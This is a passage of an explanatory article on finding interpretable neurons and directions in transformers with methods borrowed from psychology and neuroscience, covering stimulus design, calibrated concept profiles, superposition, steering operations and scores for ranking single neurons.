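# Finding interpretable units in transformers with methods from psychology and neuroscience, and steering with them

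## Transformer parts, and how psychology and neuroscience find what a part does

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, using a very large number of unlabelled weights adjusted during training. Anyone can look at the weights of a public model, but this does not reveal which of them matter for recognising French, say, or for staying polite.

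Psychologists and neuroscientists have a comparable problem with brains. To find out what a piece of tissue does, they present controlled stimuli, record the responses, try to decode the stimulus from the recording, and study how behaviour changes after injury or electrical stimulation. Researchers now run the same kinds of experiment on language models to learn whether they can find parts that stand for a concept, and whether they can then use those parts to control what the model does. Finding such a part does not guarantee control, because a part can respond reliably to a concept and still have little influence on the output.

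### One token's path through the network

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. It predicts the next token from the vector at the last token, "is", after a series of updates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes these updates as additions. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and every block in the network takes it as input and adds its own output to it.

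Each layer contains two blocks. The first consists of attention heads, the components that move information between positions. At position $i$, a head adds

$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}\,x_j W_{OV}$$

to the stream, where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix, and the attention weights $a_{i,j}$ sum to one. The head computes the weights by matching a "query" vector from position $i$ against a "key" vector from each position up to and including $i$. A head with a large weight on "France" can therefore carry information about France forward to "is".

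The second block is a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). It multiplies the stream by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function $g$. The numbers that come out are the activations of the MLP neurons, and the block's output is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_u n_u\,w^{\text{out}}_u,\qquad n_u=g(x\cdot w^{\text{in}}_u).$$

A neuron's input weights $w^{\text{in}}_u$ determine which texts activate it, and its output weights $w^{\text{out}}_u$ determine what it adds to the stream once active. A researcher who only records activations learns which texts activate the neuron, but not what it adds to the stream.

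After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and "Paris" should have one of the highest. Because every block only adds to the stream, each logit is a sum with a separate term for each head, each MLP and the original embedding (leaving aside some normalisation steps). Those terms give only direct contributions. A head in an early layer can also affect the output by changing what later blocks receive, and detecting this effect takes an experiment.

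Studies differ in what they call a "neuron" or a "unit". Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for a value that has just passed through the nonlinear function, and call any other single number a "unit" or "dimension". Other studies use "neuron" or "unit" for one coordinate of the output vector of a whole block or an attention head. The studies are easier to compare if "unit" means any single component that a researcher reads or changes, whether an MLP neuron, an output coordinate or a whole attention head, but each mention of a study then has to specify which kind it used.

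Ferrando and colleagues consider MLP neurons more likely to be individually meaningful because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. If a network applied two matrices in a row without such a function between them, one could rotate the intermediate vector by any angle, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get identical outputs, so no coordinate of that vector would be special. This reasoning does not extend to the coordinates of the residual stream.

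### The methods and their counterparts

| In brains | In a language model | What the experimenter learns |
|---|---|---|
| Recording from a single cell | Reading one unit's activation | Which inputs the part responds to |
| Imaging contrast; functional localizer | Comparing units' activations on two matched sets of text | Which parts respond more to one kind of input |
| Neural decoding | Probing | Whether a pattern across many parts carries some information |
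| Lesion | Ablation | Whether behaviour depends on the part |
| Electrical stimulation | Steering | Whether driving the part changes behaviour |

A contrast compares responses to stimuli that have a property with responses to matched stimuli that lack it. A functional localizer is a standard contrast that picks out the brain regions serving one function. The textbook example of such a region is the fusiform face area, which Kanwisher and colleagues described in 1997 as selective for faces. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations.

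Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence that such methods yield into four kinds. A response is sensitive to a feature if it carries information about the feature, specific if little else makes it vary, invariant if it stays the same when other features change, and functional if later processing uses it. They define sensitivity as

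$$\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)},$$

the share of the uncertainty $H(s)$ about the feature $s$ that knowing the response $r$ removes. Recording, contrasts and decoding bear on the first three kinds. Only functionality concerns use, and it takes lesions or stimulation (or their counterparts) to test it well.

All of these measures depend on which features the experimenter thought to vary. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experimenter looking for the brain's response to ripeness in apples, using a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green apples tend to be unripe. The experimenter would mistake a response to redness for a response to ripeness. Testing a variety that can be ripe while green would expose the error.

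Another weakness of decoding is that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A sufficiently powerful instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Researchers therefore use interventions to test whether the model uses the information. Ablation, which corresponds to a lesion, removes a unit's contribution, but a null result is hard to interpret. Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which researchers switched off many attention heads with little observable effect on important kinds of performance.

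Transformers are mostly easier to measure and control than brains. Functional MRI averages over the responses of hundreds of thousands of neurons (*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, 2024), and electrodes reach only a sample of cells. A transformer's activations are numbers that the program computes anyway, so a researcher can record all of them at every token without measurement noise, and the same text will give the same numbers again apart from rounding. Brain lesions are usually permanent and rarely follow the borders an experimenter would have chosen. In a model, a researcher can change only the chosen units, by an exact amount, for a single run, and the next run starts from the intact network. Researchers can also do an experiment that is impossible in a brain, such as copying one component's activation from a run on "The capital of France is" into a run on "The capital of Germany is" to see whether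 the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris.

Some difficulties of studying brains remain in transformers. Even an exact intervention can put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce, and any odd behaviour may then be due more to that state than to the unit's function. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, also note that models with billions of weights have millions of neurons, and that the field has no generally accepted way to decide which ones deserve attention. Position can't narrow the search, because the neurons in a transformer layer have no spatial arrangement. A localizer therefore returns a list of units in a model, rather than the patch of neighbouring tissue it typically returns in a brain.

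### Three ways to steer

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without retraining. Three operations serve as its building blocks. A researcher can set a unit's activation $h$ to a fixed value, multiply it by a factor, or add a vector $v$ to a whole activation vector $x$:

$$h\leftarrow c,\qquad h\leftarrow \alpha h,\qquad x\leftarrow x+\beta v.$$

For an MLP neuron, the first two also amount to adding a vector. Setting neuron $u$ to $c$ changes the block's output by $(c-n_u)\,w^{\text{out}}_u$, and scaling it by $\alpha$ changes the output by $(\alpha-1)\,n_u\,w^{\text{out}}_u$. Both move the residual stream along the neuron's output weights, but the size of the change depends on the neuron's activation in different ways. Suppose the activation is 0 at one token and 2 at the next. Setting it to 5 adds five times the output weights at the first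 token and three times at the second. Tripling it adds nothing at the first token and four times the output weights at the second, so scaling has no effect where the neuron is inactive. Adding $\beta v$ makes the same change at every token, and $v$ need not match any neuron's output weights.

Ablation is the case $c=0$ (or $\alpha=0$), although researchers also ablate a unit by substituting its mean or its value on another input. The dose of a steering change is the number of units changed and the size of each change. Spillover is any change in the model's behaviour other than the intended one.

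### Superposition

All this is harder because concepts often don't have their own neurons. Neuroscientists once discussed the hypothetical "grandmother cell", a neuron active only for one's grandmother, but have largely given up the idea in favour of representations distributed over many cells. Neurons in language models also often respond to several kinds of input, and such neurons are called polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

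The usual explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. If there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two neurons. Red is the point $(1,0)$, green is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue is $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which makes three arrows at 120° to one another. The first neuron is positive for red and equally negative for green and blue, so its value is the same for both. Shi and colleagues show that a later stage can still recover all three colours if they occur one at a time. This stage takes the inner product of the two neurons' values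 with each colour's arrow and replaces negative results with zero. If only red is present, at strength $t$, the red readout is $t$ and the green and blue readouts are $-t/2$, which become zero, so recovery is exact. If all three colours are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and both neurons are at zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no colour. Superposition therefore works well for features that are rare and seldom occur together.

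It also makes features harder to find with simple tools. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share one dimension, where one pushes the value up and the other pushes it down. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, a decoder that sets negative values to zero accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for half, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

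How much superposition occurs in real language models is less certain than its popularity as an explanation suggests. Mixed neurons don't prove it, because they can arise without it. If two features are stored on two neurons, one each, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, although the features don't overlap and no information is lost. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Either way, changing a neuron that seems to represent French may also affect other concepts, and removing the best French neuron may do little because French may be spread over many neurons. A researcher who chooses to work with neurons, heads, or directions across many neurons is therefore making an assumption about how the model stores concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*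 (2026) reports that single-concept and mixed neurons can coexist in one layer, so that assumption could hold for some concepts and fail for others.

### Single cells or populations

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement. The Sherringtonian view is that particular neurons and the connections between them explain cognition. It is named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing connections between nerve cells. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, is that the joint activity of whole populations of neurons explains cognition. Researchers who take this view describe that activity as a point moving through a space, and single neurons matter only for what they contribute to the space.

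Data from experiments on monkeys judging the direction of moving dots can fit either view. On the Sherringtonian account, cells in one visual area signal motion to cells in the parietal cortex, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. But many of the parietal cells don't show this pattern individually, and it appears when researchers combine their activity. Sherringtonians can point to cells whose individual responses are strikingly orderly, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Hopfieldians reply that training a population to navigate produces such cells as a by-product.

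Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, apply this division to language models. They align circuit analysis, which traces connections between neurons or features, with Sherrington, and their own approach, which reads and alters population-level representations, with Hopfield. They argue that a purely circuit-based account is incompatible with the finding that networks often keep working after researchers remove entire layers. That seems too strong, because a circuit with redundant components would also keep working.

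Neuroscientists studied populations of neurons in humans partly because scanners average over too many cells to allow single-cell analysis. Transformers don't have this limit, so the same experiment can score every neuron and every direction on the same texts. Researchers can then measure whether neurons or directions work better for a given concept, and the answer could differ between detecting the concept and controlling it.

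### Finding a part is not yet explaining it

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that finding a neuron whose removal reliably spoils a behaviour falls short of finding a mechanism. A mechanistic explanation specifies which entities take part, what each of them does, and how their organisation produces the result. The ablation shows that the neuron takes part, but not what it does.

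They propose explanations at four levels and illustrate them with factual recall:

- The computational level states the task. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and attribute, and the model must complete (France, capital, ?).
- The algorithmic level gives the steps. One candidate procedure raises the scores of attributes associated with the subject, with the relation and with both together, combines the scores, and picks the highest.
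- The level of primitives names the basic operations. Here that could be a key-value memory, in which a key detects a pattern and a value supplies the associated information.
- The implementation level says which parts of the network carry out the operations. MLP neurons are plausible candidates, since their input weights can act as keys and their output weights as values.

Localisation experiments provide evidence about the last of these. Cognitive neuroscientists had the same gap in their understanding of speech. They knew for a long time which circuits were involved, but understood what each one did much better only after theorists had proposed the computational steps. Vilas and colleagues also ask for severe tests, which a proposed mechanism would probably fail if it were false. At a minimum, the mechanism should predict something that is not equally true of an untrained model.

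Someone who only wants to control a model may not need to know its algorithm if, for example, setting a neuron makes the model write French. But Vilas and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues on factual recall in a GPT model, which found that intervening on the layers that carried a fact did not necessarily edit it effectively. Vilas and colleagues suspect that a step-by-step account of recall would have described those layers' role more accurately, which is plausible but untested. Whether or not they are right, the result suggests that locating information in a model does not reliably show where to intervene.

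## Designing the stimuli

The choice of texts in an experiment largely determines what a unit seems to represent. For example, a researcher might want to find the MLP neurons that respond to a `for` loop in Python. Two programs with a `for` loop also differ in their variable names, length, depth of nesting and surrounding code, and a neuron's activation varies with all of these. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) therefore treats a neuron's reading as a distribution, with one value for each text in a population that the researcher chooses. A different population could change the mean of that distribution, and with it the concept the neuron appears to represent.

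### Three ways to choose the texts

The simplest way to make stimuli is to write a few prompts by hand from a template. The strictest template is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the property of interest, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". BLiMP, a widely used collection of English minimal pairs, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentence as a localizer and keeps the units whose activations differ most between the two.

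When a unit responds differently to two matched prompts, topic and length can't explain the difference, because both prompts share them. But the researcher also chooses what the prompts share, and the result may depend on that choice. Wilam cites findings that circuits identified on templated prompts behave differently on other prompts. The prompts can also differ in more ways than the researcher intended. For example, an ungrammatical sentence is usually also less probable, so a unit that responds to any surprising word could be mistaken for a grammar unit.

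Stimuli written for human readers may need different words for a transformer, because tokenizers split some words into several tokens. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) adapts 48 items from an experiment on human readers, in which one adjective fits the subject of the sentence and another fits a distracting noun. In "The pumpkin near the child is carved", "carved" fits the pumpkin and "upset" would fit the child. Some of the original nouns took up several tokens, so "pumpkin" became "stone" and "proprietor" became "owner". The paper also checks the items on the model, much as psychologists norm stimuli with human volunteers. The adjective that fits the subject should be more probable after the full sentence, and after a version with only the subject, than after a version with only the distractor.

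A researcher can also sample passages from real text. These are realistic, but they keep the correlations between properties that exist in the world. Real apologies, for example, often come with "please" and "thank you", just as redness came with ripeness in Pohl and colleagues' apples. The model may also have seen the passages in training, and there is no matched set of passages whose activations can be subtracted.

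Wilam's alternative is to sample prompts from a declared distribution. The researcher lists every factor around the target, measures how often each factor's values occur in a reference corpus, generates prompts at those rates, and logs every draw.

| | Template | Corpus sample | Declared distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and wording | Constant | Vary freely | Vary at known rates |
| Length and surrounding text | Constant | Vary freely | Vary at known rates |
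| The target's word in another role | Rarely present | Mixed in | Has its own set |
| The neuron's ordinary behaviour | Unknown | Mixed in | Has its own set |
| What a repeat consists of | The same prompts | Another sample | A new draw at the same rates |

### Building a calibrated concept profile

Wilam generates three sets of prompts. When the target is the `for` loop, set A contains real loops, with everything else sampled at the rate it occurs in the corpus. Set B contains the token `for` in a string, a comment, a name or a list comprehension instead. Set C is ordinary code generated without regard to any target. In sets A and B, Wilam records every MLP neuron only at the first token of the target.

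A neuron's activation $x$ at that position has four sources, namely the target's role, the particular prompt, the token itself, and the neuron's usual level and spread at such positions. Averaging over set A removes the influence of particular prompts. Subtracting the average over set B removes what the token contributes in any role. Set C supplies the neuron's usual mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, which turn activations into comparable units:

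$$z=\frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0},\qquad \text{profile entry}=\overline{z(A)}-\overline{z(B)}.$$

A neuron with $\mu_0=0.4$ and $\sigma_0=0.5$ might have a mean activation of 1.9 on set A and 0.9 on set B. Its standardised means are then 3 and 1, so its entry is 2. The neuron's mean activation is therefore two standard deviations higher when the token is in its role than when it is not. A neuron with $\sigma_0=10$ and the same raw difference would get an entry of only 0.1.

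Neurons behave differently on keywords than on names, and differently early in a prompt than late. Wilam therefore measures $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ separately for four classes of token in each fifth of the prompt, which gives 20 kinds of position. Comparing response sizes across training also requires the raw difference, because $\sigma_0$ shrinks as the model trains. Standardised size rose during training for 144 of 169 constructs, while raw size fell for 148.

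To find the noise, Wilam draws sets A and B twice. Each prompt has a core, which is a structural version of the target such as a loop over a range with a two-statement body, and surroundings such as names and neighbouring lines. Both draws use the same cores with new surroundings. If $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the two resulting profiles, the distance

$$d=\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$$

is the "twin unit", and Wilam expresses differences between profiles as multiples of it. With a cosine of 0.986, $d$ is about 0.17. This unit understates the noise, because it leaves out the variation that other cores would bring. Wilam discovered this when reliability estimates corrected by the unit came out above 1 for about 150 constructs, and now gets intervals by resampling the cores.

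Nine checks then test whether the prompts and the arithmetic work on the model being studied. The researcher should not interpret the profile if either of two checks fails, meaning that shuffling the labels of A and B still leaves a profile of similar size, or that two halves of the same set differ as much as A and B do. Failing any of the other seven only limits what the researcher may claim.

### Results on a code model

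Wilam applied the method to OpenCoder-1.5B, an open code model with 147,456 MLP neurons. The starting list had 206 Python constructs, of which 63 were grammar elements and 143 were built-in names. Wilam built prompts for 188 of them. Of the other 18, seven share their visible token with other elements in a way that left no usable family of cores, and eleven belong to recent syntax that was too rare in the reference corpus of 253,398 files. Each construct had 720 prompts per set in each draw, made by combining each of eight cores with 90 surroundings. Another 19 constructs then dropped out because the tokenizer too often produced different pieces at the position of interest, which left 169.

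| Check | What it tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Twin agreement | Whether two draws give the same profile | Median cosine 0.986 |
| Convergence | How many prompts the profile needs | Median 56 of 720 |
| Length | Whether longer prompts change it | Affects 49% of the neurons for `for` and 55% for `with`; median 2.4% |
| Re-weighting | Whether another mix of surroundings changes it | Moves it by a median of 2.34 twin units |
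| Calibration | Whether the stated intervals are wide enough | Too narrow for 33 of 188 constructs |
| Companions | Whether A and B have the same neighbouring constructs | Fails in all eight constructs where it applies |
| Shuffled labels (gate) | Whether a profile remains without real labels | Real profile 10.7 times the null's 95th percentile |
| Split half (gate) | Whether two halves of one set differ | Real profile 12.8 times the null's 95th percentile |
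| Smallest allowed spread | Whether the lower limit on $\sigma_0$ matters | Negligible |

The results passed both gates by a wide margin, but only for the 31 constructs with the necessary recordings. Re-weighting the surroundings moved the profile more than twice as far as drawing new prompts did, which is a strong argument for declaring the distribution. Two groups could therefore both use large, careful samples and still disagree because they sampled different kinds of code.

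The companion check shows that matching is hard even with a generator designed for it. Wilam allowed a neighbouring construct's share to differ by at most 0.15 between A and B, but the largest differences ranged from 0.19 to 0.68. These could be corrected for only two constructs. The correction moved the profile of `for` by 2.95 twin units without changing which neurons stood out beyond the noise. It moved the profile of `with` by 5.50 twin units and did change which neurons stood out.

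Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest entries a construct's carriers. For the `for` loop, the carriers from the two draws of prompts overlap by 0.87, compared with 0.05 by chance. The carriers of the loop and of the comprehension, which use the same word in different roles, overlap by only about a quarter. An indented `for` and an unindented one are different tokens in the same role, and their carriers overlap by about half. Which neurons are carriers therefore depends on both the token and its role, which a study without set B would probably have missed. For most constructs, combining different kinds of position in the baseline changed the list of carriers more than redrawing the prompts did.

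Two other results suggest that the profiles reflect something the model learned. The carriers from the two draws overlapped by 0.28 in an untrained network and by 0.84 at the first trained checkpoint. For 14 of the 16 constructs tested, switching off the carriers hurt the final model's predictions more than switching off random sets of the same size.

Wilam studied only MLP neurons, in one model, with short prompts in one programming language, so the results don't cover attention heads, the residual stream or long contexts. The reference corpus is Python, while the model was trained on 607 languages. The prompts are valid code with randomly drawn names, such as a loop over `closing_brace_pos_store.closing_brace_pos`, which few programmers would write, and Wilam did not compare them with real code. The method detects only concepts on the researcher's list, so it can't discover new ones.

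### What the stimuli borrowed from psychology contain

Few studies of language models describe their stimuli this fully. Many reuse sets that neuroscientists or psychologists have already validated on people. This saves work, but the original designers matched the stimuli on features that might distract a human reader, and a model may respond to other differences.

**Sentences and non-words.** The standard localizer for the human language network contrasts sentences with lists of pronounceable non-words. *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (2023) uses a version in which participants see twelve words or non-words, one at a time, for 450 milliseconds each. Researchers then pick the 10% of voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) with the strongest difference inside each of five broad areas marked out in advance, as *Partially canonical axes in large language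 model representations* (2026) describes. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the same type of stimuli, but used 240 sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, whereas human participants typically see 96.

The sentences and the non-word strings have the same number of items, but the sentences also have meaning, grammar, familiar words and a predictable next word. A tokenizer usually breaks a non-word into fragments, so the model also receives different tokens, even when the sequences are equally long. The contrast therefore has what Wilam calls a set A, but no set B.

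AlKhamissi and colleagues separated some of these differences with new stimuli in four conditions, which neuroscientists had also used before:

| Condition | Word meanings | Sentence structure | Example (opening words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Yes | Yes | THE SPEECH THAT THE POLITICIAN PREPARED |
| Scrambled words | Yes | No | IN BECAUSE NEW ROBBERY SOON |
| Jabberwocky | No | Yes | AFTER THE BONTER MELIVERED THE PERLEN |
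| Scrambled non-words | No | No | WAS DURING CUSARIST FICK PRELL |

A unit that responds equally to sentences and to scrambled words can't be tracking sentence structure. The stimuli also include equations, C++ code and random characters with the same number of tokens. These can rule out the possibility that a "language unit" responds to any orderly text. The original localizer can't, because its only orderly text is English.

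**False beliefs and false photographs.** Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others. In a false-belief story, someone puts an object in one place, another person moves it, and the reader has to work out where the first person will look. The control is a story about a photograph or other record that has gone out of date. Both stories require the reader to distinguish a false representation from the facts, but only the false-belief story requires reasoning about someone's mental state.

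*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used ten belief stories and ten photograph stories as controls. The photograph stories have no human agents, so a unit that responds to people, or to names and pronouns, would separate the two sets perfectly without representing a belief. Twenty stories are also very few for a search this large. If a unit's activations are unrelated to the contrast, the chance that all ten belief stories rank above all ten controls is 1 in 184,756. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, has 131,072 output coordinates across its blocks, so about 0.7 units should separate the stories perfectly by chance, and many more should come close.

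Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, address both problems. They had GPT-5 generate 1,400 stimuli from published examples, 100 for each of 14 conditions. Besides outdated records, their controls for false beliefs include descriptions of people, descriptions of objects, and stories in which the reader must infer a hidden mechanical cause. The descriptions of people rule out units that respond to any mention of a person, and the mechanical stories rule out units that respond to any inference about something hidden. For stories about economic games, the target and the control differ only in the final question, which is about what Ben believes about an unfair offer in the target and how much money he will have in the control.

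In chat models, even this pair differs at the last token before the answer, where Tsvilodub and colleagues record activations. The unfinished statement there ends in "believes that" for the target and "will now have" for the control. A unit could separate the two because it responds to the word "that", or because the model predicts a clause in one case and an amount in the other. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared text embeddings of the generated and original stories and found no clear separation in 13 of the 14 conditions. This is evidence that GPT-5 imitated the originals well, but it doesn't show that targets match their controls. No one has confirmed with brain scans that the new stories activate the human theory-of-mind network.

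**Hard and easy arithmetic.** The multiple-demand network is a set of brain regions that respond more strongly to harder tasks of many kinds. Jamaa and colleagues looked for a counterpart using 100 hard and 100 easy addition and subtraction problems. The hard problems use numbers from 100 to 200 and the easy ones use numbers from 1 to 20, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers could be mistaken for one that responds to difficulty. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. These tasks have little in common apart from difficulty, so a unit that responds more to the harder version of each would be a much better candidate.

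*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) includes a memory task of this kind, in which the model sees a list of words and must say which of two words was on it. The easy list has 8 words and the hard one has 48, so difficulty coincides with length. Both models answered every item correctly. The 48-word list is hard for a person, but perfect accuracy gives no evidence that it was harder for the models. Researchers who borrow a hard-versus-easy contrast should check that the model makes more mistakes, or is at least less confident, on the items meant to be hard.

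**Questionnaire items.** *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) uses the 60 statements of the BFI-2, a questionnaire for the Big Five personality traits. Each statement belongs to one of five domains: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality or open-mindedness. To find MLP neurons for extraversion, Harada and Hamada compare the 12 extraversion statements with the other 48. They put every statement into the same prompt, which asks the model to classify it and lists the five labels both before and after it. They record at the last token, which is therefore the same for every statement.

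This controls the token well, but at the last token the model is about to produce a label, so a neuron that prepares the word "Extraversion" would look the same as one that recognises sociable behaviour. Giving the model the same statements with another task, such as counting the words, would help to distinguish the two. The label is also easy to misread, because half of the items in each BFI-2 domain describe the low end of the trait. A statement about being quiet is an extraversion item, as is one about being talkative. A neuron that is selective for the domain may therefore represent the topic of sociability rather than a high level of it, and activating that neuron may not make the model more extraverted.

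### An example: stimuli for an apology

Wilam argues that the design also works for ordinary language if the researcher supplies a few parts that Python already provides, mainly a way to decide whether a word is in its role. A parser can determine whether `for` starts a loop, but whether "sorry" is an apology depends on the situation. The researcher could define an apology as the speaker expressing regret to someone for something the speaker did to them. Human annotators, or a classifier checked against them, would then label occurrences of "sorry" in a reference corpus of emails and conversations.

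A transformer reads from left to right, so the text that decides the role must come before the token at which the researcher records. "I'm sorry I broke your gate" and "I'm sorry you lost your gate" are identical up to and including "sorry". The activations at "sorry" would be identical too, and their difference would be zero for every neuron. The prompts therefore have to describe the incident first:

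| Set | Example, ending at the recorded token |
|---|---|
| A: apology | I backed into your gate last night and bent the hinge. I'm sorry |
| B1: sympathy | The storm hit your gate last night and bent the hinge. I'm sorry |
| B2: refusal | I backed into your gate last night and bent the hinge. I'm not sorry |
| B3: description | Your gate has hung from a bent hinge since last night. It looks sorry |
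| C: ordinary text | The council votes on the new bus timetable on Tuesday |

Each control removes a different alternative explanation:

| Confound | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The word "sorry" | A neuron for the word looks like a neuron for the act | Every B set ends in the same token |
| Politeness words | "Please" and "thank you" accompany real apologies | Insert them at equal rates in A and B, then count them |
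| Politeness in general | Apologising is a polite act | B1 is about as polite as A |
| Topic | Apologies mention damage, delays and blame | A and B share their incidents |
| Admission of fault | The neuron may respond to confessions | B2 contains the same confession |
| Length | Longer messages may contain more apologies | Draw lengths for A and B from one distribution, then test padded versions |
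| Position | Neurons behave differently early and late in a text | Place "sorry" in the same fifth of the prompt, and take $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ from that fifth of set C |

Pooling the three B sets would undo part of this work. If a neuron responds to politeness, it might average 3 on both the apologies and the sympathy set, and 0 on the refusals and descriptions. The pooled mean of B is then 1, so the neuron shows a difference of 2 and looks like an apology neuron. Tsvilodub and colleagues borrow a stricter rule from brain imaging and score each unit by its smallest difference from any control set. Under this rule the neuron scores 0, because it responds equally to apologies and sympathy, and it is not selected.

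Before running the model, the researcher should also test whether a trivial rule can tell the sets apart. An early version of the deduction task in *Logical subspace in LLMs* asked the model to judge statements as true or false. The rule "answer true if the queried word appears in the text" got all 800 items right without any deduction, so the task had to be rebuilt. For the apologies, the researcher can check for such rules with a simple classifier trained only on word counts or prompt length. It will identify the refusals by the word "not", and the sympathy set is useful partly because it doesn't have that flaw.

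The cores would be kinds of apology, such as one for damage, one for lateness or one with an offer to make amends, and a second draw would change the names, places and surrounding sentences. Ordinary language varies in more ways than generated code, so Wilam's median of 56 prompts is only a rough guide to the number needed, and the researcher would have to run the convergence check again. The researcher could then build the same sets for "apologise" and "my fault" and compare the resulting lists of neurons. Judging by the two tokens for `for`, the lists might have only about half their neurons in common, and those shared neurons would be more likely than the others to represent apology rather than a particular phrase. The researcher could also test whether neurons found with generated prompts respond to real apologies, using emails that played no part in the search.

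## Scoring single neurons by their responses

The simplest way to find neurons that respond to apologies is to test every neuron separately. A researcher runs the apology prompts and the other prompts through the model, records each neuron's activations, and calculates how well those activations separate the two sets.

The best-known early success came from a recurrent network rather than a transformer. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained it to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the training data had no sentiment labels. Setting this "sentiment neuron" high or low also made the network write positive or negative reviews. But sentiment is one of the main ways reviews differ, so a model trained on all kinds of text might not have a single neuron for it.

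### From activations to a ranking

A neuron has one activation per token, but the researcher needs one number per sentence. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) uses the neuron's highest activation in the sentence. If the activations in two four-token sentences are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, 2, 2, 2, the maxima are 8 and 2, while both means are 2. The maximum therefore suits concepts that a single word can express. It also tends to be higher in longer sentences. If a neuron has a 1% chance of a strong activation at each token, it will have at least one in about 10% of ten-token sentences and 33% of forty-token sentences. Recording at one fixed token, as Wilam does, avoids this problem, but the researcher has to know where the concept appears.

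The researcher then sorts the sentences by these numbers and scores the order. Suau and colleagues use average precision (AP). Suppose four of ten sentences are apologies, and a neuron puts them at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7. At each apology, the researcher calculates what share of the sentences down to that rank are apologies, and then averages the four shares:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac11+\frac22+\frac34+\frac47\right)=\frac{1+1+0.75+0.571}{4}\approx 0.83.$$

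A perfect order scores 1. A random order of these ten sentences scores 0.53 on average, so 0.83 is less impressive than it looks.

### What different scores miss

Researchers also use simpler scores. The difference of means is the neuron's average activation on the apologies minus its average on the other sentences. The t statistic divides this difference by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_0^2/n_0}},$$

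where $\bar x$, $s^2$ and $n$ are the mean, variance and number of sentences in each group. Four invented neurons show how much the choice matters:

| Neuron | Four apologies | Six other sentences | Difference of means | t | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9, 8, 5, 2 | 6, 4, 3, 1, 1, 0 | 3.5 | 1.91 | 0.83 |
| Q | 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.22 | 6.06 | 1.00 |
| R | 40, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 8.5 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
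| S | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 | −4.5 | −9.67 | 0.28 |

The difference of means ranks R first because of a single sentence, and ranks Q far behind although Q separates the groups perfectly. This score favors neurons with a large range, and *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) notes that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers. Comparing raw differences across a whole model may therefore mostly pick out the layers with the largest activations.

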